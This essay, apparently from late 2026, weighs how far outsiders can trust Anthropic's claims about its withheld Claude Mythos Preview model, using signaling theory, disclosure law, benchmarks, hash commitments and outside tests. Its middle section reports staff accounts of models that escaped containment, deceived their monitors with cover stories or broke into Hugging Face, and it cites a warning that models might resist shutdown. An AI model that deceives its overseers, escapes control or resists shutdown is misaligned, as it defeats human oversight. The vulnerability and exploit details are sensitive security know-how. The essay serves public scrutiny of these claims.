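*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, is the classic economic analysis of how much people can learn from someone who knows more than they do and wants something slightly different. One person, the sender, knows a fact and can say anything about it without penalty. The receiver hears the message and chooses an action that affects them both. In the paper's main example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants the action to exceed it by a fixed amount.

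Suppose a model's danger and the seriousness of the public's response are both measured from 0 to 1, and the developer always wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the facts justify. The public can't take the developer's figure at face value, because a developer whose model rates 0.5 would then say 0.6. But the developer can credibly say whether the model is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the public responds with 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the public responds with 0.65. A developer whose model rates exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. Developers with safer models prefer 0.15 and those with more dangerous models prefer 0.65, so they tell the truth.

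No finer scale would work in this example. If the developer wanted a response 0.25 or more above the truth, readers could not learn even this crude distinction from what it said.

In this example, the word "dangerous" covers the top 70% of the scale. When speakers lean towards exaggeration, their alarming messages are the vaguest. If a developer wanted to sell its model and leaned towards understating the danger by the same amount, it would draw the line at 0.7, and "low risk" would cover the bottom 70% of the scale.

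This weakens Khlaaf's inference from vague language to bad motives, because an interested party will tend to be vague even if it never lies. But it supports her conclusion that outsiders couldn't learn much from the language.

The mathematics assumes that the sender speaks once, faces no penalty for what it says, and can't be checked. Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system could be checked, because the makers of those systems would eventually know whether it was true. A company that makes such claims repeatedly also has a reputation to lose. Anthropic risks much less with a phrase like "reshape cybersecurity", which it also used, because it is harder to check.

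### What withholding cost

Anthropic also withheld the model, and actions can be more convincing than words. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why, using the example of employers who can't see how productive applicants are. One group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive group 1 but the more productive group only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the less productive don't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything useful.

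The signal works only if it is less of a burden for people who really have the quality, because even a heavy burden doesn't separate them from people who lack it if it is equally heavy for everyone.

Withholding can work in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would make $5 billion by releasing a model to everyone, but expects to lose $4 billion of that to lawsuits and angry customers if the model is dangerous. Withholding then costs $5 billion if the model is harmless and $1 billion if it is dangerous. If the publicity from withholding is worth $2 billion, only a developer with a dangerous model will withhold it, so outsiders can learn a lot from the decision.

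Now suppose a developer that withholds its model from the public can still make $3.5 billion by selling access to selected partners. Withholding a harmless model then costs only $1.5 billion, which is less than the publicity is worth. The developer of a harmless model will therefore withhold it, as will the developer of a dangerous one, so outsiders learn nothing from the decision about which kind of model a developer has.

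Anthropic's arrangement was partly like this. It promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. The free use was a cost to Anthropic, but the later payments made withholding the model cheaper, though Anthropic hasn't said how much it expected to earn from them. A shortage of computing power would also have made withholding cheaper, because chips that weren't running Mythos could serve customers of other models.

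Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up by withholding Mythos. Some admirers guessed that releasing the model would have raised revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That looks too high, since third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, even after Anthropic had released several newer models. The gain from publicity is just as hard to estimate, but it could have been large. At a valuation of $965 billion, a 1.2% rise is worth as much as Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Releasing Mythos might also have impressed investors, so the publicity counts as a gain only if withholding the model impressed them more.

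Amodei listed "delaying Mythos" among the decisions that had required Anthropic to give something up, and he acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions involved sacrifice and saw no scheme behind them, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

The decision to withhold the model is still better evidence than the announcement alone. Anthropic boasted about the zero-days that Opus 4.6 found, but still sold that model. If withholding models were an easy way to advertise, we would expect developers to do it much more often.

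Anthropic also gave Mythos to some of its biggest competitors, which made a false claim riskier because they could have embarrassed Anthropic if the model had been ordinary. But not all of them would gain from exposing a false claim. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were partners in the project, and almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud businesses.

### What silence can reveal

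A developer chooses what to leave out as well as what to say. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why a listener should be suspicious of an omission. If a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it but doesn't have to, buyers who understand this will assume the worst when the seller keeps quiet.

Suppose a developer knows, and could prove, what share of the flaws its model reports are false alarms. Outsiders with no information might first guess 50%. But any developer with a lower rate would benefit from publishing it, so silence suggests a rate above 50%, and a better guess is 75%. Then a developer with a rate of 60% would also want to publish, so outsiders would raise their guess about silent developers again. In the end, only the developer with the worst rate has no reason to publish.

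Outsiders can draw conclusions from a developer's silence about a figure only if the developer has the figure and can easily prove it, and outsiders know both. Anthropic could have published a false alarm rate without helping attackers, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why it was missing. But a week after the announcement, Anthropic may not have known the rate, because checking thousands of reports takes time. It said it would publish more data as companies fixed the flaws. The longer it waited after that, the more outsiders could infer from its silence.

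Sometimes a company has another reason to be silent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment for the column in October, citing the rules that restrict what companies can say before a share sale. Anthropic would have given that answer whatever the truth was, so outsiders can learn nothing from it.

The same reasoning applies to safety claims. If a developer's system cards usually include a certain test and the new card omits it, readers should suspect a bad result until the developer gives another explanation.

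### Statements with penalties attached

Lying to investors can be expensive. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1* (2026). Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement or omission in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down. The risk section takes up 93 of the document's 335 pages. SpaceX, which had sold shares earlier in the year, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk section, according to Boston 25 News. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a very wide range of risks.

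Investors who lose money may sue over a risk that the company failed to mention, but hardly anyone sues because a disaster in the prospectus didn't happen, so lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic would probably have included the warning of catastrophe in its prospectus even if it thought one was very unlikely, so the warning is only weak evidence of danger. It also uses the word "could" and isn't about any particular model.

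The more specific statements in the filing are worth more. Anthropic wrote that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company also said that in September 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. A false account of a past event would be much easier to challenge in court than a false warning about the future.

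Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus and trying to sound like a normal company, though some readers were struck by how alarming the document was. If he is right, this is weak evidence against the theory that Anthropic talks about danger to attract investors. A prospectus is where the company speaks to investors most directly, but lawyers tone down most prospectuses.

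California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The ban covers exaggerating a risk as well as hiding one. On paper, a developer that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would be breaking the law just as much as one that concealed a real danger.

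In practice the ban is fairly weak. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely overestimated its model because of impressive test results would be safe, and so would one that sincerely underestimated it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face the civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

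The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's main warning about Mythos was that people could use it to break into software. An attack directed by people may not fit the definition, in which case the ban wouldn't cover a false warning about it.

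The law therefore makes a developer's statement slightly more credible. It helps most when the claim is precise, the law covers the risk in question, and the developer has internal documents that could prove the claim false.

### The staff warnings of November 2026

Employees have seen tests that outsiders haven't, and their interests differ from the company's. In the Axios report of 24 November, Mills wrote that some of them feared executives would choose profits over safety. Employees could lose their jobs for giving a warning, and it might also lower the value of any shares they own. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price before the market opened that day. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall, but this case doesn't support the idea that talk of danger raises the share price.

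Mills's sources made factual claims that the companies' records could confirm or refute. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Whether anyone could ever release such models safely is a judgement, and the sources disagreed about it. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

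The researcher whom Mills quoted at greatest length said that "if" developers keep making models much smarter, the models will be able to trick people. This is a forecast by someone who knows the field, not testimony that an existing model can do it.

Public events support some of the factual claims. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which makes it more plausible that staff have trouble containing unreleased models. Mills mentioned that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. That would be strong evidence of ability but little evidence of danger.

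The more than two dozen sources work at two companies, and many of them may have seen the same tests, read the same internal messages or persuaded one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than their number suggests. If 24 witnesses were independent, and each one's statement were only twice as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, the combined likelihood ratio would be nearly 17 million, which would leave no reasonable doubt.

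Suppose that if the claim were false, there would be a one-in-five chance that something the sources share, such as a frightening test result with a harmless explanation, would mislead all of them. Then their agreement is at most five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, however many sources there are. An outsider who first gave the claim a 30% chance of being true could raise that to 68% at most.

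A reporter also tends to hear from people who are worried enough to talk. If 5,000 people at the two companies knew about the models and only 1% thought the models were too unsafe to release, a reporter could still find 50 people to interview. Mills reported that "many" employees held this view, but without a survey nobody can say whether they were a majority or a small minority.

IBTimes UK also cited the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that the attitudes of people he knew at AI companies had begun to shift in June. That might be separate evidence, or Curran might know some of the same people.

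The companies' replies add a little. The spokespeople whom Mills quoted didn't deny that the debate was taking place. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called fears like these a distraction. But he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. He has an obvious interest in the labs continuing to buy chips, but he may still be right.

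After the report came out, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". If they testified under oath, lying would be a crime, which it is not in an anonymous interview. Legislators could also ask each witness what they had personally seen, to find out how many separate observations the two dozen accounts were based on.

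## What a developer can show while keeping the model back

A developer that withholds a model can still publish some of what the model produced. Anthropic's security researchers did this on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), they described their tests, explained a few flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, and promised to publish more later. An outsider can check some of this evidence without trusting Anthropic, but has to take the company's word for much of it.

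### Comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox web browser that runs the code in web pages, and Firefox's makers had since fixed them. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more.

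Both models worked on the same flaws, so the test separates skill at writing exploits from skill at finding flaws. The researchers didn't say how many attempts Mythos had. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, gives success rates of 1% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos, which would mean about 250 attempts each. With that many attempts, luck can't explain the gap.

According to a footnote, the target was a stand-in for part of Firefox, without the sandbox (a barrier that confines a hijacked web page) or the browser's other layers of defence, which a real attacker would still have to get past. The 181 successes are attempts, not separate flaws, so Mythos could have exploited the same few flaws repeatedly if they were much easier to exploit than the rest. The test is strong evidence that Mythos writes exploits far more reliably than Opus 4.6, but weak evidence about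 how many flaws it could exploit.

Anthropic also runs its models against about 1,000 open-source projects. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where those programs take in data. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of what the program does next. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos reached levels 1 and 2 a total of 595 times, levels 3 and 4 a handful of times, and level 5 on ten separate targets.

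Here, outsiders know how many attempts there were. Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs is one in 700, and all three models had the same targets and the same number of tries. If Opus 4.6 had been as likely as Mythos to take over a program, the chance of Mythos getting all ten takeovers would be about one in a thousand. The targets were fully patched, so no fix already published had closed the flaws Mythos used. Mythos did a little over twice as well as the earlier models on the bottom two rungs, and the earlier models never reached the top one. This fits Anthropic's claim that the biggest jump was in exploiting flaws.

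But Anthropic built the ladder, ran the tests and graded the results. The problem remained with its later models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software and large computing budgets. It also found that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and contamination.

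In another experiment, the researchers gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Mythos picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, which could be as few as 21 of the original 100. The researchers then described the two exploits they thought showed the model at its best. Both needed a special permission that most well-protected machines switch off.

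Mythos could have read about these flaws during training, and according to a footnote, it referred to published exploit guides in a few cases. The researchers doubted that memory explained the results, because Mythos had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws. Most of those exploits were secret, though, so outsiders couldn't judge the argument.

The researchers also published failures. Mythos found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It also couldn't build a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting these failures, which makes the successes it reported somewhat more believable.

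### Why new flaws are better evidence

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because Mythos had nearly reached the top of their existing tests. Zero-days also avoid memorized answers, since training data can't describe a flaw that nobody had found. The model may have learned from similar flaws, as human experts do.

A flaw that is new to Anthropic may not be new to everyone. Writing for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined the company's public list of findings in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. In several cases, a fix seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. The security company AISLE had found one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Outsiders should therefore check whether a supposed zero-day was really unknown, although an earlier fix doesn't mean that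 the model memorized the answer, since the fix may have appeared after its training.

A computer can confirm that many of these flaws are real. Most of the flaws in the post are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors as a program runs. If the model supplies a file that makes the tool report an error, the error exists regardless of how the model described it. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's makers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Once a flaw is public, anyone with the file and the old version of the program can repeat the check.

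Logic flaws, in which a program does what its code tells it to do but not what its programmers intended, trigger no such alarm. For example, a login page might let in someone who has no password. A tool can't detect this unless someone has told it what the programmers wanted, so a person usually has to judge. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their near-perfect check isn't available for these flaws, which include complete login bypasses and weaknesses in encryption software. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume that the low rate of false alarms for memory errors also applies to logic flaws.

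The alarm doesn't measure severity either. Anthropic's announcement used the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg as one of its three main examples. The technical post explains that this flaw isn't critical and would probably be hard to exploit. The discovery is good evidence that Mythos finds mistakes other tools miss, but it does little to show that Mythos is dangerous.

Another example is a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who wanted a flaw like this should therefore expect to pay closer to $20,000 than $50. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but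 a curious teenager probably couldn't.

### From 198 reports to thousands

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, but people had reviewed only a small number of them. Outside contractors had checked 198 reports by hand, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model. In 98% the two ratings were at most one level apart, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

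If the 198 reports were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%. But the researchers said they sent the highest-severity findings to human reviewers, and findings chosen because a model rated them highly will tend to include some that it overrated. The unreviewed findings could also differ in other ways, for example by including more logic flaws.

Anthropic's May update included figures that can be used to check the projection. It covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Six security firms had reviewed most of them, and Anthropic had reviewed a few itself. The reviewers found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were of high or critical severity. They therefore agreed exactly with the model's ratings on at most 62.4% of the flaws, far below the 89% in April. Leaving out the false alarms raises that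 limit to 69%.

The rate seemed to recover in November. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its findings showed 88.0% exact agreement across 1,868 reviewed flaws on 2 November. But this figure covers only flaws on the company's disclosure list, and Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, so those that reviewers judged minor were probably less likely to be included. Reviewers confirmed 96% of the model's high and critical ratings as high or critical, compared with 62% in May. Anthropic's models or methods may have improved, but the choice of which flaws to include probably explains much of the difference.

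The 88% is also an average, mostly over flaws that the model had rated high. When the model rated a flaw critical, the firms agreed only 56% of the time.

| When | Which findings reviewers checked | What they confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports | Exactly the model's severity rating | 89% |
| May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | A real flaw | 90.6% |
| May | The same 1,752 | A real flaw of high or critical severity | 62.4% |
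| November | 1,868 on the disclosure list | Exactly the model's severity rating | 88.0% |
| November | 302 of those, which the model rated critical | Critical severity | 56% |

The projection of more than a thousand critical flaws depends on the ratings in the last row. At the 56% rate, the firms would agree with only about 560 of a thousand "critical" ratings from the model, though they would raise its ratings of some other flaws.

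The broader claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is much better supported. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of them. Anthropic calculated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed if the rate so far continued. The total would pass 2,000 if slightly more than one in five of the 4,450 unreviewed flaws were confirmed, so the reviewed sample would have to be extremely misleading for the claim to be false.

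Counting the same flaw twice can also inflate a total. When many copies of a model search the same code, several may report the same mistake in different ways. Some of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings.

### Hash commitments

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hash commitments for some of the flaws. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to make two different files with the same string.

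A commitment works like this:

1. The developer writes a file that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the string, but keeps the file secret.
3. It reports the flaw to the software's maker, who has time to fix it.
4. It publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the result matches the string from step 2, the developer hasn't changed the file since then.

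If the strings match, outsiders know that the developer had the file when it published the string. They don't know whether the model found the flaw, because an employee could have found it without the model. They also don't know how serious the flaw is or how many attempts failed, since a developer could publish fifteen strings after fifteen attempts or after fifteen thousand. Until the developer releases the file, outsiders can't check what it contains, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the files "could be empty".

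A developer with no real files could still publish the strings today, but it would be unable to produce the files when they were due. Commitments are therefore most useful when they have a deadline and outsiders check whether the developer meets it. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each file no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

The April post contains fifteen strings. Eight stand for exploits or other demonstrations and seven for written reports, covering browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen, encryption software and virtual machines. On 17 July, 101 days after publication, the post still showed all fifteen strings in place of the files. That was within the limit, because Anthropic would have had until 20 August even if it had reported every flaw by 7 April.

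By 2 November, the limit had passed for any flaw that Anthropic had reported before 20 June, unless it had granted an extension. The dashboard had by then revealed flaws that resemble some of those in the April post, including one in virtual-machine software and one that let attackers get past an encryption library's certificate checks. These may be the same flaws, but the dashboard uses a longer version of the hash function and a different file format, so outsiders can't use its strings to confirm the April commitments. They need the original fifteen files.

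The dashboard has a much larger set of commitments, with 7,349 entries by November, and some of them show the whole process. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026) covers a memory error that Mythos found in Unicorn, a program that imitates computer processors. Anthropic dates the commitment to 9 April, the day Unicorn's maintainers received the report. The maintainers released a fix on 4 August, and Anthropic published the file on 17 August, 130 days after the report. Anyone can download the file and check it against the string.

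The Unicorn file also shows how little a matching string can prove. Mythos found the flaw by reading the code, and the report that Anthropic published alongside the file says nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. The file has no steps for reproducing the error and no input that would trigger it. Better evidence that the flaw is real comes from Trail of Bits, the security firm that reviewed it, and from the maintainers who fixed it. The file does include severity ratings from Mythos and the firm, both medium. The matching string shows that Anthropic hasn't changed those ratings since it published the string, but not that they are right.

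The date of a commitment needs checking too. Anthropic notes that the dates on the dashboard come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the string or first listed it. A saved copy of the page is better evidence of when the string appeared.

A developer could also commit to many claims and reveal only those that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a string from its list, though it marks some entries as withdrawn. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or about 9%. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, someone already knew about the flaw, or an edit to the file produced a new string. If it does so before revealing the file, outsiders see only the string and its date, so they can't tell which reason applied.

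In June, Garrity complained that ten findings had passed 90 days without any details appearing. He found that Anthropic's policy gave different timetables in different places and allowed extensions, which makes it hard to say when the company has broken its promise. He also noticed that the list left out a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the only Mythos flaw in the April post with a public identification number. The list included it by November.

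### The facts that Khlaaf found missing

In April, Heidy Khlaaf told Mashable that Anthropic had left out the rate of false alarms, a comparison with existing security tools and the amount of human review. Anthropic has since provided most of the information on false alarms, part of the comparison and little about human review.

**False alarms.** Anthropic reported 45 days after the announcement that about 9% of the high and critical findings reviewers had checked by May were false alarms. By November, reviewers had checked 6,376 findings of all severities, and 5.8% were false alarms. These rates are low, but they cover only the findings that reviewers had checked, about a sixth of the 37,966 that Anthropic's models had produced. A flaw also counted as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainers saw no need to fix it.

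In April, Carlini and colleagues said contractors validated every report before Anthropic sent it to maintainers. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that independent check, and it warns these may contain false alarms. It says it sometimes sends unchecked reports because maintainers ask for them.

**Existing tools.** The April post compared Mythos mainly with Anthropic's own earlier models. It mentioned that automated testing tools had missed the FFmpeg flaw, but the researchers chose that example after the fact. The post doesn't include a fair comparison, which would give Mythos and the best conventional tools the same software and budget and count the flaws each one missed.

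Anthropic later compared Mythos with other AI models on tests that academics had designed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. Mythos took full control of the engine for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any with the same testing software. Anthropic ran its own models, but a program scored the attempts and the academics who designed the test verified the results. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. One other model could also frequently exploit flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In that test the main security defences were switched off.

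All of those flaws were already public, so the models could have learned about them in training. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, said that for one of its flaws, Mythos carried out a plan he had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. He knew of no public information about that technique, so Mythos is unlikely to have memorized it.

Anthropic's own SCONE-bench avoids the problem by using 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, so the test left it little room to do better.

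Anthropic hasn't said how many hours people spent on each finding, but it says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws. Garrity estimated in June that getting through all the findings would take about 2.4 years at the pace so far. He acknowledged that many might never reach maintainers, because reviewers might reject them.

The April post also contains evidence on how much help the model needs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a working exploit. They didn't say how many engineers had tried this and got nothing. For the attacks on web browsers, Mythos built the first stage by itself, and then the researchers worked with it to make the attack more severe. Khlaaf told Mashable that the post showed a need for expertise that Anthropic played down in its marketing.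 That seems fair for the browser attacks but less so for the FreeBSD flaw, where the researchers said nobody had helped after the first request.

The missing details bothered other experts too. Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, thought there was "something fishy about the data" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* because Anthropic reported so many flaws and so few fixes. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, that doesn't undermine Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model, because its best evidence of a lead concerns exploiting flaws.

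### Outputs that prove themselves

Readers can check some outputs without trusting the developer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If the computer accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether the company has a financial motive. OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors.

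People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same thing as the theorem in the manuscript, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would pass. A checked proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had.

Mills mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased Claude. How outsiders can check it depends on its form. If someone writes the whole proof in Lean, outsiders can check it without access to Claude. If it is an ordinary written argument, specialists will have to read it, which can take a long time for a famous problem. Until the proof has been confirmed in one of these ways, outsiders should treat the hypothesis as unproved.

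A working exploit proves itself in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues were more confident in two of their Linux exploits than in their explanation of them, because running the exploits gave full control of the machine. But unlike a mathematical proof, a published exploit for an unpatched flaw could be used to attack people. Outsiders can usually check an exploit safely only after the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

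A claim that a model is safe is harder to support in this way, because a single output can show that a model can write a working exploit but not that it can't. A developer could use hash commitments to fix its test plan in advance and later prove that it hadn't dropped the tests that went badly. Outsiders would still have to judge whether those tests were hard enough.

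## Checks by software maintainers, security firms and other models

People who couldn't use Mythos Preview could still test part of Anthropic's claim by checking whether models already on sale would find the flaws Anthropic had described. If so, criminals had much the same ability before April, and Mythos added little danger. Software maintainers who received reports from Mythos could also judge whether the reports were any good.

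### Cheap models and the showcased flaws

The first well-known test came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that uses its own AI system to find and fix security flaws. Within two days of the announcement, he reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Code that handles requests for files over a network copies a credential into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking its length. A longer credential overwrites neighbouring memory and can give an attacker control of the machine. All eight models that Fort tried spotted the flaw, including a very small one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

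The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler, because it depends on a missing check combined with what happens when a 32-bit number overflows. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort gave the models the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, so they didn't have to search the rest of the code. He also explained where the function's data came from and sometimes added a hint, such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points towards the OpenBSD flaw. He acknowledged that this made the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone. He argued that a good harness (the software that gives a model tools, divides up the work and filters its answers) would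 narrow the search to similar pieces of code anyway. But a harness would also give the model thousands of harmless pieces, which it would have to recognise as harmless.

Most of the models couldn't reliably tell flawed code from repaired code. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave the models the FreeBSD function again, both before and after FreeBSD had repaired it. They found the flaw in all 20 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

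These models were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to warn about the flawed code as about the repaired code. If one function in a thousand has a flaw like this, a warning raises the chance that a function is flawed from one in 1,000 to about one in 680. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than repaired code, which looks a lot like flawed code. But even if the models flagged only 5% of harmless functions, about 49 of every 50 warnings would be wrong.

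Fort also didn't test whether any of the models could write a working exploit. He asked how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible outlines. Mythos had needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes through an opening that took about 300 at a time, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the other models suggested this. Some proposed other plausible-looking routes, but Fort never ran them. He agreed that exploits may need a more advanced model.

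There is some evidence that exploiting this flaw didn't require Mythos once the flaw was public. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile account of Anthropic's claims, a group called Calif.io exploited it with Opus 4.6, a public model, on 29 March. That was three days after FreeBSD released its fix and nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Calif.io already knew where the flaw was, and experts may have steered the model.

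### Searching a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the complete file containing each flaw and asked each model to find the vulnerability eight times per flaw. No model gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. In one of the 40 OpenBSD runs, the model named the right function as its main finding. GPT-5.4 did the same for FreeBSD in two of its eight attempts, so Semgrep's statement that no model had found the flaw was a little harsh.

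Semgrep then repeated the test with only the flawed function. On the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading commercial models had named the right function first in 2 of 24 runs when given the whole file, but did so in 24 of 24 when given the function alone. Most of the apparent skill in Fort's test therefore came from his having already found the right place in the code.

But Semgrep's test has weaknesses too. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts has a 66% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Semgrep also couldn't run Mythos, so nobody knows how often Mythos would have succeeded with the same file and simple request. Anthropic's harness, by contrast, let Mythos run the software and test its guesses.

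Fort then built a harness himself. *System Over Model* describes it as a program that goes through code one file at a time. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file's likely weak points, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding over several rounds to filter out mistakes. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs in total. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep simply asked it. These are very few runs, but they fit Fort's argument that the harness matters a great deal.

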